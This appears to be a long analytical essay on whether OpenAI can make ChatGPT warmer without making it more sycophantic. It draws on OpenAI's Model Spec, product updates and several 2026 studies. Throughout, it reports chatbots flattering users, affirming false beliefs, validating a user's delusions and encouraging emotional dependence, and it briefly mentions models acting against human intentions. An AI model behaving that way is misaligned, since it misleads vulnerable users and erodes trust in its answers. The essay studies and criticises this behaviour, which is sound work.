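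OpenAI adopted some of the changes that came out of the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its September 2025 update to the Model Spec included several improvements based on the public's input. The company chose the prompts, decided which proposals to accept and did not check the final wording with participants, so "consultation" would describe the process better than "democratic". Still, few companies publish the rules for their chatbots, let alone the survey data behind a revision.

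OpenAI also suggested that future work might define several defaults, each reflecting "different perspectives and value systems". This would go further than the present menu, which is about tone. Several defaults could suit questions on which people's values differ, such as how frankly to discuss sex or how much to defer to parents. But on vaccines or weather control, two of the subjects Kirgis and colleagues used, a default built around what one group prefers to hear could flatter the whole group.

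## Whether OpenAI treated warmth as the risk

OpenAI's statements in spring 2025, and most of its decisions since, suggest that it did not think it had made ChatGPT too friendly. A reader of its two posts could easily conclude that it did, because OpenAI blamed the April failure on ChatGPT's personality, and many people notice friendliness first in a personality.

### Warmth, flattery, agreement and reliance

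Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they failed their driving test after running a red light, and that they think the examiner wanted them to fail. Someone who calls a chatbot "too nice" could mean any of four things.

| What they might mean | An example |
|---|---|
| Warmth | "I'm sorry. What a miserable way to spend a morning." |
| Flattery | "You're obviously a better driver than most people with a license." |
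| Unwarranted agreement | "You're right, that examiner was out to get you." |
| Emotional reliance | The user stops telling friends about bad days because ChatGPT is easier to talk to. |

Flattery and unwarranted agreement are both sycophancy. As with the medication answers, a curt version would be no better, and a sympathetic reply can still mention the red light.

Emotional reliance is different because it describes what happens to a person over weeks rather than a flaw in an answer. Even if every reply were kind, accurate and free of flattery, the person might still end up with nobody else to talk to.

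Warmth is therefore a worry for two separate reasons. A model that learns to be kind might also learn to agree with users, and even a perfectly honest model might be so pleasant that people come to depend on it. A company could take one of these worries seriously and overlook the other.

### What OpenAI wrote during the rollback

OpenAI did not use the word "warm" in either post. The closest word is "supportive", which it used three times in the first post and not at all in the second.

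OpenAI came closest to blaming warmth when it said that being supportive could have "unintended side effects." But "supportive" can mean being kind to someone or taking their side, and taking their side becomes sycophantic when they are wrong. The word "disingenuous" suggests that OpenAI objected to dishonest support rather than to support in general.

In the second post, OpenAI came closer to the worry about reliance, but it presented sycophantic behavior, rather than friendliness, as a possible cause of over-reliance. The testers' unease about tone and style may not have been about friendliness either, since the over-the-top validation that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report is a different thing.

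The emergency system prompt is better evidence, because OpenAI wrote it in a hurry to stop the flattery at once. OpenAI told the model to "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user", to be direct, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI had asked for natural conversation and "genuine curiosity" in the passage this replaced, which Willison reproduced, but not for warmth, so it added "warmly" as part of the remedy. If it had thought friendliness was the cause, it would have told the model to be neutral or reserved.

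The word "yet" suggests that whoever wrote the prompt saw some tension between warmth and honesty. OpenAI also asked for professionalism, which limits how familiar a warm chatbot can be. But these few lines were meant to last a couple of days, and OpenAI had already set out its policy in its Model Spec.

### Warmth in the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec required warmth in the version in force that April. Under the heading "Be empathetic", OpenAI told the model to "demonstrate warmth and gentleness", and it gave this rule the same rank as the rule against sycophancy. A cold reply could break the rule. In one example, a user announces with many exclamation marks that they are going to be a lawyer. A reply that congratulates them and then asks whether they feel ready for so much work fails because it plays down their joy.

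OpenAI also gave an example of encouragement that goes too far. When a user complains of still being bad at drawing faces, OpenAI rejected the reply "I bet you're better than you think" as overly optimistic and unhelpful. It preferred a reply that agrees faces are hard and suggests exercises. The model hasn't seen the drawings, so praising them would be flattery, even if kindly meant.

OpenAI was less careful about reliance in the document. It wanted the model to sound by default like a colleague rather than "a close personal friend". Yet when a user confides that ChatGPT is their favorite AI, the approved reply is that "it means a lot" and that ChatGPT looks forward to many more conversations. In the same section, OpenAI tells the model not to pretend to have feelings.

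The same section discouraged the model from ending conversations before the user did. If a user mentions that they might watch a movie that night, the model should ask whether they have picked one. Replying "Have fun" is a violation because it sounds like a goodbye. This is ordinary good manners in a single chat, but testers had complained that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, and little in OpenAI's written rules supported that complaint. Under the rules, the model was at least supposed to let people go once they had said goodbye.

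The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec kept the passage on sycophancy word for word, which makes sense because the April model had broken the rule rather than exposed a gap in it. Warmth, however, lost some of its authority, since its nearest equivalent in that version, "Be warm", is only a guideline. OpenAI probably made this change in September, when its release notes recorded expanded principles for the default personality. The change made warmth easier to adjust but did not restrict it, which suggests that OpenAI did not consider warmth dangerous.

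OpenAI did restrict one kind of warmth. In October, OpenAI (2025) added a root-level section on isolation and reliance, "Respect real-world ties". In one example, a user feels a little lonely one evening. The approved reply expresses sympathy and offers to talk, which OpenAI labels "Provides warmth without escalating closeness". In the rejected reply, ChatGPT says it wishes it could hold the user and adds, "You are so special to me." In another example, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends, and the rejected reply suggests that they "focus on what you already have here with me".

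That last reply also agrees that the friends are a disappointment, so it is sycophantic as well as possessive. But the reply to the lonely user makes no false claim about the world and endorses no bad plan. OpenAI rejected it only for the closeness it offers. So by October 2025, the company did see a risk in affection that presents ChatGPT as someone who loves the user or as a substitute for other people.

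### Joanne Jang on attachment

Staff at OpenAI had worried about attachment to chatbots long before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a dispute in 2020 over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's language model and let people create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their companions. Some OpenAI employees thought this was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

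The worry returned in 2024 with a more humanlike voice mode for ChatGPT. Outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when they finished trying it. This led OpenAI to run a study with MIT, and the researchers were surprised to find that voice mode made no difference. In April 2025, OpenAI's own evidence therefore linked harm to heavy use rather than to how human the chatbot sounded.

A few weeks after the second post, Joanne Jang described OpenAI's approach in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (Jang, 2025). The default personality, she wrote, should be "warm, thoughtful, and helpful" without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user. She called this "warmth without selfhood". She wrote that ChatGPT can apologize for a mistake or answer "I'm doing well" as small talk, but that OpenAI should not give it a life story, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would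 invite unhealthy dependence.

Jang distinguished between whether a model is conscious, which she thought science could not currently resolve, and how conscious it seems to people. OpenAI can influence how conscious a model seems through the examples and tone it rewards in post-training. She thought the danger was a model that appears to have an inner life, and that OpenAI could remove that appearance while keeping the model friendly.

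Parts of her own essay suggest that this would not be enough. She conceded that even people who are certain that AI isn't conscious can become deeply attached to it. She also worried that handing over listening, soothing and affirming to systems that are "infinitely patient and positive" could change what people expect of each other. A chatbot can be patient and positive without a backstory, as long as it is warm and available at any hour. People can also form a bond with a chatbot that isn't designed to encourage one.

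TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* objected that people already felt intimate with AI, however carefully OpenAI designed it. Some of Jang's readers objected for the opposite reason, including one who commented that people in such relationships knew what they were talking to and that OpenAI should trust its users instead of "flattening" their interactions.

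Jang did not mention sycophancy in the essay, although OpenAI had rolled back the update only weeks earlier. She treated attachment as a separate problem with a separate remedy. The distinction is clear, but it leaves out how the two can combine. According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), ChatGPT's flattery helped win the trust of Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who came to believe he had made a world-changing discovery.

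### GPT-5 and the complaints of coldness

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 is a better test of its priorities than anything it wrote, because users objected when the company reduced validation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the August 2025 model as less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking, which fits its lower sycophancy scores. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend, and a few compared the change to a breakup, as TechRadar's *People are falling in love with ChatGPT, and that’s a major problem* reported.

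GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in several ways at once, so it is hard to know whether people who called it cold missed kindness, praise or being told they were right. Kirgis and colleagues also found that, in the chat interface, GPT-5 showed less "escalation", their term for raising the emotional or dramatic pitch of a conversation. A user who had enjoyed that intensity could well find GPT-5 cold even if it was courteous.

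OpenAI made two concessions within days. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that the company had intended to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but after the complaints it let paying users keep it. OpenAI also promised to adjust GPT-5. In a post quoted in Santa Clara University's *The flip side of interacting for too long with a chatbot*, Altman wanted a personality warmer than GPT-5's but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

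"Annoying" is a poor standard for this purpose because a company can make a chatbot less annoying either by reducing its flattery or by making the flattery more skillful. The Santa Clara article also quotes an engineer who thought users had turned against the April model because it was bad at sycophancy, "coming on too strong and breaking the illusion". If the engineer is right, aiming for a model that most people don't find annoying could produce flattery that users no longer notice.

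OpenAI described its change more carefully. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company's explanation that GPT-5 had felt "too formal", which is a complaint about its warmth rather than how readily it agreed with users. *GPT-5 is supposed to be nicer now* (Ha, 2025) reports that OpenAI promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery".

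But both phrases are praise. "Good question" is honest feedback if the model says it only about good questions, and mild flattery if it says it about most questions. A plain greeting or an expression of sympathy would have been a safer example of warmth, because neither makes a claim about the quality of what the user wrote. OpenAI was at least testing this version for sycophancy. Tom's Guide reported that the friendlier version had already provoked its own backlash.

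In mid-October, Altman went further. He announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked in GPT-4o. Adults would also be able to have erotic conversations, reversing a ban that dated from the Replika dispute. The same month, Turley declared the "Code Orange" because the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users.

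In his announcement, Altman treated the mental health problem as largely solved, but users' dependence on chatbots was one of the less resolved parts of it. Researchers at the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises but still fell short when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Making the model less validating had not been enough to fix how it handled dependence, and OpenAI was about to make it friendlier.

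### Warmer by default

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and described its most-used version as "warmer by default". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) explained that users wanted AI to be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had become strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and had openly rebelled when it changed.

OpenAI published pairs of answers to show how GPT-5.1 differs from GPT-5. When a user asks for ways to relax, GPT-5 goes straight to a list of tips. GPT-5.1 begins, "I've got you, Ron", and mentions that he has had a lot going on lately before giving much the same tips. The second answer is warm without being obviously sycophantic, though it sounds more like a friend than the colleague OpenAI had described in April.

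In a more troubling pair, a user who spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replies that "most people probably didn't think that" and explains that we overestimate how much others notice. The warmer GPT-5.1 replies, "no, they didn't." It adds that most people would have crumbled a bit, that colleagues who noticed probably respected the user for carrying on, and that doing so was "resilience".

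GPT-5.1 had no way to tell what the colleagues thought, and most people would not crumble over spilled coffee. By the standard in the Model Spec's drawing example, its answer gives too much encouragement on too little evidence. However, the stakes are trivial, the reassurance is probably correct, and GPT-5's answer also describes the user as "competent, not clumsy". One pair of examples from a product announcement can't show how the model usually behaves. But OpenAI chose this pair to illustrate warmth, and the warmer answer is also more flattering and more certain about what the colleagues thought.

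OpenAI's clearest statement on the subject came the next day, when a spokesperson told Axios that warmth and behaviors like sycophancy are "often conflated, but they come from different behaviors in the model". The spokesperson said OpenAI can train and test them independently, so ChatGPT can become friendlier without becoming more agreeable or less accurate.

The statement makes OpenAI's official view fairly clear, but it contains no evidence. Also, even if two behaviors can be tested separately, training one may still change the other. For example, after OpenAI rewarded playful, nerdy answers under one preset, mentions of goblins appeared under the other presets.

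It also did not address Axios's main concern, which was emotional attachment. OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of users send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. A model could be friendlier without being more agreeable, as the spokesperson promised, and still increase that number. OpenAI did tell Axios that it was working with experts to understand what healthy interactions with a chatbot look like.

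The Brooks case partly supports OpenAI's distinction. Steven Adler examined the transcript and concluded that more than 80% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks should have been flagged for overvalidation, unwavering agreement or affirming that he was unique. These were OpenAI's own measures of behavior that mental health experts say can worsen delusions. Simple friendliness is not among them, but that also means the results cannot show whether it made Brooks more willing to believe what he read.

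*OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (Çıtak, 2025) presented the warmth control that OpenAI added in December as part of a response to complaints that earlier models had been too sycophantic or too cold. One slider cannot address both complaints if warmth and sycophancy are separate. Someone who wants a kind chatbot that will tell them they are wrong needs more warmth and less agreement, but OpenAI offers a control only for warmth.

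### Changes of tone in 2026

OpenAI sometimes toned down its models after making them warmer. Less than three weeks after its January 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality, it made the same model's answers "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's use of teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which push people to send another message. A company interested only in keeping users talking would have had good reason to leave those phrases in.

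On 13 February, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The model had been at the center of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions, and Silberling reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Paying users had been able to choose it for six months after its planned retirement. Some users had compared losing GPT-4o to a breakup, but OpenAI gave only 15 days' notice when it confirmed the date on 29 January. It later gave users of o3, a model known mainly for reasoning, 90 days' notice.

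When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May, OpenAI promised more accurate and more personal answers with fewer gratuitous emoji. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) suggests these changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. One of the changes is greater accuracy, and people also come to depend on a chatbot because it is usually right.

In September 2026, Lance Ulanoff's TechRadar opinion piece *View your relationship to the user as one of equals* drew attention to a different kind of persona. Its title comes from a prompt that also tells the model to "feel no obligation to be subservient". The instruction might reduce sycophancy, since an equal can be friendly and still disagree. It might also make the chatbot seem more like a person with its own standing, which Jang had wanted to avoid. Ulanoff connected the prompt with six incidents OpenAI had just disclosed,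 in which its models acted against human intentions. The prompt is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to treat ordinary users, but it shows that a developer can discourage deference without asking for less warmth.

### Principle or commercial need

This record can be read as showing that OpenAI sincerely distinguishes warmth from sycophancy and has tried to reduce sycophancy while keeping the warmth. A more cynical reading is that the company needs people to enjoy ChatGPT, and the distinction gives it a respectable reason to make the chatbot friendlier whenever they complain.

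The order of events suggests that OpenAI was sincere in distinguishing warmth from sycophancy. It had written separate rules for the two before the April update, asked for warmth in its emergency prompt, and published Jang's views in the weeks that followed. All this came before anyone could complain that GPT-5 was cold, so OpenAI did not invent the distinction to justify making GPT-5 warmer. On the cynical reading, it is also hard to explain why OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating at all, since the A/B test of HH had just shown that people came back more often to a model that flattered them.

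Commercial need better explains what happened after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer in August and November because users wanted it, and by October its head of product was openly worried about competition. Commercial need also better explains the return of GPT-4o, which was warmer than GPT-5 and much more sycophantic. OpenAI had test scores showing this. If sycophancy was the fault, letting people pay to keep the more sycophantic model is hard to defend on principle.

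The defense of keeping GPT-4o available relies on a different principle, that adults may choose a chatbot that isn't good for them. Suddenly taking away something they are attached to can also hurt them. Some OpenAI employees had argued for adult choice in the Replika dispute. But the people most determined to keep GPT-4o probably included many of those most attached to it, and OpenAI let them keep using the model it knew was worse at disagreeing with them.

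The two readings are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. OpenAI's principle permits warmth without specifying how much, and the Model Spec sets no clear limit short of ChatGPT declaring its love or competing with the user's friends. Users' complaints and OpenAI's need to retain users have therefore had a lot of influence over how warm ChatGPT is. OpenAI could make it warmer every few months without breaking its rules on sycophancy if its spokesperson was right that warmth does not make ChatGPT agree with users more. If the spokesperson was wrong, each increase would have brought back a little of April's sycophancy, even if OpenAI was sincere in distinguishing the two.

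## Whether warmth can be separated from sycophancy

OpenAI's claim that it could make ChatGPT friendlier without making it more agreeable depends on how warmth and sycophancy are connected. The strictest view is that warmth is a form of sycophancy, so a chatbot that sympathizes with its user is already flattering them. A weaker view is that the two are different, but training a model to be warmer tends to make it more sycophantic. Someone could accept the weaker view and still believe that a careful developer can control both together.

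If the strictest view is right, OpenAI's claim is false. If only the weaker view is right, the claim is overstated, because a company that has to work against sycophancy as a side effect of warmth cannot treat the two as independent.

### Whether sympathy counts as sycophancy

Researchers who measure sycophancy disagree about whether to count sympathy as part of it. Myra Cheng and colleagues built a test called ELEPHANT, which extends the definition of sycophancy beyond agreeing about facts to include protecting the user's self-image. It uses language models to check replies to personal questions for three features: acknowledging the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving direct advice, and accepting the user's framing of the situation. A reply with more of these features counts as more sycophantic.

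Some of ELEPHANT's prompts come from people who asked an online forum whether they had behaved badly, and whom the forum judged to be in the wrong. If a chatbot answers with three sentences of sympathy and a vague suggestion, the person may leave believing they were right, even though nothing in the answer was false.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that this treats ordinary kindness as a fault. They give the example of a user whose peers have just humiliated them for insisting that the Earth is flat. A model can tell this person that the humiliation sounds painful and that the Earth is round. Agreeing that the Earth is flat would be sycophantic, while lecturing them on physics and ignoring the humiliation would fall into what the researchers call the "paternalism trap".

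To test the objection, they had a model write 50 pairs of replies to ELEPHANT's prompts. Both replies in a pair opened with the same sympathetic sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion the facts supported and the other took the user's side. In one case, new parents would not let the grandparents hold their baby because the grandparents had refused flu shots, but gave priority to relatives who had only tried to get vaccinated. The honest reply said that a health rule had turned into a test of loyalty. The flattering one called the user an incredible parent and the grandparents selfish.

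ELEPHANT's grader for acknowledged feelings flagged all 50 honest replies and 48 of the 50 flattering ones. Its grader for framing told the two apart much better, flagging 10% of the honest replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when the researchers varied the style of the replies, the framing grader flagged at least 70% in every style, including the five written to reach the right conclusion.

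They then instructed the model to write 200 replies with no sympathy. ELEPHANT's grader for acknowledged feelings flagged only 2.5% of these, while the FIGS grader marked 56.5% as failing the user in some way, usually by ignoring what they had shared. One reply went to a person whose fiancée's father had suddenly died, and who then found an affectionate email chain in the father's private correspondence. It included the instructions "Delete nothing, block nobody, investigate nothing" and did not mention the death.

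Pulipaka and colleagues designed these replies to expose a weakness, and the grader whose results support them applies their own rules. They argue persuasively that ELEPHANT's scores cannot show whether a feature was appropriate, though they do not claim that it detects the wrong features. A developer who relied on the score for acknowledged feelings would think a model had improved when it had only become colder. OpenAI's Model Spec also distinguishes empathy from agreement.

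The dispute may also bear on complaints that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI trained the model with a reward for low sycophancy scores. If the grader counted sympathy as a sign of sycophancy, the training would have discouraged kindness along with flattery. OpenAI has not published the grader's instructions, so this is only a possibility.

### Warm and cold models compared

The FIGS test has 500 scenarios. In each, a language model plays a user who exchanges ten messages with the model under test, five from each side, and presses for the answer they want. Another model grades the whole conversation. In 390 scenarios, the main question is whether the tested model was sycophantic. In the other 110, it is whether the tested model acknowledged what the user had shared without exaggerating it or overriding the user's choices.

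With an ordinary system prompt, xAI's Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2% of the relevant scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%, the two lowest rates among eight models. But Grok failed to respond properly to the user's feelings and choices in 26.4% of the scenarios that tested this, while GPT-6 Astra failed in 0.9% (one of 110). Sympathy and sycophancy are therefore unlikely to be the same thing, since the two models were about equally sycophantic but differed greatly in sympathy.

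Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published a personality benchmark in October 2026 in which the warmest model was not the most sycophantic. This is further evidence against treating warmth and sycophancy as the same trait. One ranking can't rule out a correlation between them, though, just as height and weight are correlated even though the tallest person in a room is often not the heaviest.

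*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgments and debates. Giving the models information about the user made them more emotionally aligned with that person, but the effect on how independently they judged depended on their role. So making a model more emotionally attuned need not make it more deferential in every case.

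Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Google's Gemma 2 to agree with people out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations involving social pressure. The model's internal activity differed so consistently between these three kinds of agreement that a simple classifier could always tell them apart, although the written answers were often hard to distinguish. All three also shared one dominant pattern, which may be a general tendency to go along with the user. The researchers proposed the three categories themselves, and none of them covers warmth without agreement. The results therefore suggest that warm agreement differs from flattery, but not that a model can be warm without agreeing.

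The strictest view therefore looks wrong. Comparisons between finished models provide much less evidence about the weaker view, because the companies that made them may have spent months removing any sycophancy that training for warmth introduced. Testing the weaker view requires making the same model warmer and seeing what else changes.

### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran this experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature in April 2026. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intentions, by signaling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. Under this definition, a warm answer can still be wrong, because warmth depends on the impression the answer makes.

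The researchers selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 answers, from a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They included factual, creative and technical requests, advice, refusals and other conversations in equal proportions, so that training would not push the models toward one kind of task. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in a warmer style, with more empathy, more informal language and more words like "we". The researchers instructed it to keep the meaning and factual accuracy exactly the same.

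They trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: two sizes of Meta's Llama, one model each from Mistral and Qwen, and GPT-4o. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came before any of the updates that led to the April rollback.

To check that the training had worked, they used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely each answer was to follow a phrase like "My friend said" and one like "The stranger said". An answer scored as warmer if it was more likely to follow the friend phrase. The other warm speakers were a lover, a mentor and an idol, and the cold ones included an enemy and an examiner. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. But a chatbot that sounds like a lover is much closer to the user than the colleague OpenAI described in its Model Spec, so the study may have tested a more intimate kind of warmth than OpenAI wanted.

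The researchers tested the models before and after on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. They added short personal statements to some questions and false beliefs to others, such as the belief that London is the capital of France. In all, they analyzed 439,792 answers.

On questions with no added statement, the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. A model that previously got 12 questions in 100 wrong would now get about 19 wrong. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on general knowledge, at 4.9. Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of 10 to 30 points in their abstract, but this average is below that range.

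| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. But the increase with sadness is large, and it did not occur with anger or happiness. If the warm models had mainly learned to placate people, anger should have had a similar effect. The pattern looks more like comforting, which may be why unhappy users were more likely to get wrong answers.

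Much of the damage was plain inaccuracy rather than sycophancy. The researchers count a model as sycophantic when it affirms a belief the user has stated, whether or not the belief is correct. Even when the user had stated no belief, the warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals'. A false belief widened the gap by roughly 4 points, and the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm one. An effort to prevent sycophancy alone could miss the errors made when the user states no belief.

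This part of the study does not depend on who is right about ELEPHANT, although Ibrahim also helped write that test. A warm model could offer any amount of sympathy and still score perfectly if it then gave the correct answer, Paris.

### Other explanations for the errors

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original and warm models a broad multiple-choice exam and math problems. Scores stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the exam. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A company that relied on such tests would have concluded that the warm models were as good as the originals.

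The warm models' answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers contained more mistakes. But after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

The most convincing check was to retrain three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). If retraining itself had caused the errors, the cold models should also have made more errors than the originals. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

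Finally, the researchers used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warmer, without retraining them. Accuracy often fell here too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest drops came when users stated false beliefs, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama. The finding is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one training method.

The cold rewriting leaves open whether the models learned to validate claims from examples that did little more than validate feelings, since the warm training answers included validating language as well as sympathy. The warm rewriting may also have softened some facts. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a random sample of 50 rewritten answers with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, a sample of that size could not rule out changes to as many as 6% of the full set, or about 220 answers.

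The experiment therefore shows that making answers warmer in a fairly natural way can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic. It does not show that warmth has this effect when developers remove all unearned validation from the training examples. OpenAI's sample answers for GPT-5.1 suggest that developers do not always remove it. For example, one answer assured a user that nobody had thought them an idiot.

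The researchers acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs, and that people may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. The danger could also be greater than they measured, because they trained on ordinary conversations rather than intimate ones and mostly tested questions with clear answers. People often want a chatbot's opinion on a marriage or a job. In an early test on personal advice, the warm models were again more likely to affirm users when they should not have.

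### Imitation and reward

Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's reversal of a "personality" update as a sign that the conflict between warmth and accuracy already affects real products, and they argue that the problem is systematic rather than isolated. In the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), Ibrahim said that making a chatbot sound friendlier "might seem like a cosmetic change", implying that it may not be one.

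But the experiment did not recreate what OpenAI said it had done in April. The researchers gave their models examples to copy, and no user rated the results. OpenAI described adding a reward based on users' ratings, which can reinforce any answer people like, warm or not. A model trained on such ratings might learn to praise a business plan in a dry, professional tone if that earned more approval.

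The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's explanation of the April failure. It adds another possible cause, because a model can become more sycophantic by imitating warm answers even if nobody rewards it for pleasing people. The researchers suggest that because people often soften the truth or tell white lies to be kind, a model trained on their writing may learn kindness and inaccuracy together. They also suggest that earlier training on human ratings may have already taught the models to prefer harmony to correctness, and that the warm examples may have brought this out.

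Imitation might also help explain why the late-March version of GPT-4o was reportedly already sycophantic. If OpenAI had made the ideal answers used in post-training friendlier for its earlier personality updates, the model could have learned some sycophancy by imitating them. OpenAI has not said it did this, and other causes are possible.

The findings count more directly against what OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios. Warmth and sycophancy can be measured separately, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, but in all five models, training for one changed the other. This suggests that warmth training tends to raise sycophancy, at least when developers do nothing to prevent it.

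### What suppressing sycophancy can cost

Trying to remove sycophancy directly also has side effects. Pulipaka and colleagues reran their eight models with a system prompt that told them to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in every model. On average, the models gave up a sound position under pressure in 5% of the sycophancy scenarios, down from 33%.

All eight models also did worse at acknowledging the user, and for five of them the change was too large to put down to chance. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, or from 1 scenario to 17. About half of the failures across all models were serious, meaning that the reply could have gone to anyone or that the model repeated the mistake after the user had raised the concern again. When the researchers tried a version of the prompt that explicitly allowed warmth, two of the four models they tested still became colder,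 so the prompt's wording does not fully explain the change.

Another possible drawback is that a model stops correcting its answers when it should. If a user says a chatbot gave the wrong dose and quotes the medicine's leaflet, the chatbot should correct its answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user merely objected and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given good evidence.

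They trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure. In one of the worst cases, a version of Llama in effect became more stubborn in general. It gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking test, but was also 49 to 54 points less likely to correct itself when shown evidence.

Training the models on both skills together helped but did not solve the problem. Across four models and four sets of questions, the two skills did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations. The researchers found that many of the same components inside the models were involved in caving in and in changing an answer for good reasons, which is a likely explanation. The models were also less likely to accept evidence when the user presented it as their own opinion than when it appeared as a reference note, so they may ignore a user who is right.

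These models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, and the FIGS results are more encouraging. None of the eight larger models failed the rule that requires a model to change its position in response to new evidence, even with the accuracy prompt. But only 55 scenarios focused on that rule, and when the researchers examined them with another OpenAI model, its first answer was often already right, so it had nothing to correct. A prompt also changes a model less than retraining does, so the FIGS results don't show that a large model would stay open to evidence after training against sycophancy.

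### Controlling both together

OpenAI's emergency prompt in April 2025 asked the model to be both warm and honest. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a more detailed version of that idea on four models. As in the accuracy prompt, they told the models to hold a position under pressure and keep praise in proportion, but they also told them to be suitably warm and to recognize what the user had disclosed. For two of the models, the table shows the share of scenarios each failed.

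| System prompt | GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra, acknowledgment | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash, acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

With the combined prompt, sycophancy fell by about half or more in all four models, and none became worse at acknowledging the user. Asking for accuracy alone reduced sycophancy even more. The trade-off is small for GPT-6 Astra but large for Gemini, which was sycophantic in a quarter of the scenarios even with the combined prompt.

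The researchers tuned the prompt by hand to score well on their own rules, so they present it as an example of what prompting can achieve on this test, not as independent proof that it works elsewhere. They also made the scenarios hard on purpose, writing two versions of each and preferring the one that a DeepSeek model had failed, so the rates in the table are probably much higher than they would be in everyday use. The grader's judgments matched people's reasonably well, but all the scores depend on them.

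Even with these reservations, the combined prompt is good evidence that honesty and sympathy need not compete in every answer. The result is also consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that accuracy often fell when they prompted models only to be warmer. Pulipaka and colleagues' prompt also spelled out what honesty required, and sycophancy fell.

The evidence is weaker on whether a company can train a model to be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding the two qualities together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as how a skilled therapist talks to a client, but they do not know whether either method would preserve both. OpenAI reported that sycophancy did not rise when it made GPT-5 warmer, but it gave no figures, which makes the report less useful as evidence.

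To support its claim, OpenAI could publish scores for warmth, sycophancy and accuracy before and after each change to ChatGPT's personality. The tests would need to include long conversations, because 94% of the sycophantic failures that the FIGS grader cited came after the model's first reply. They would also need to include unhappy users, because the models' mistakes in the Nature study increased most when the person asking was sad.
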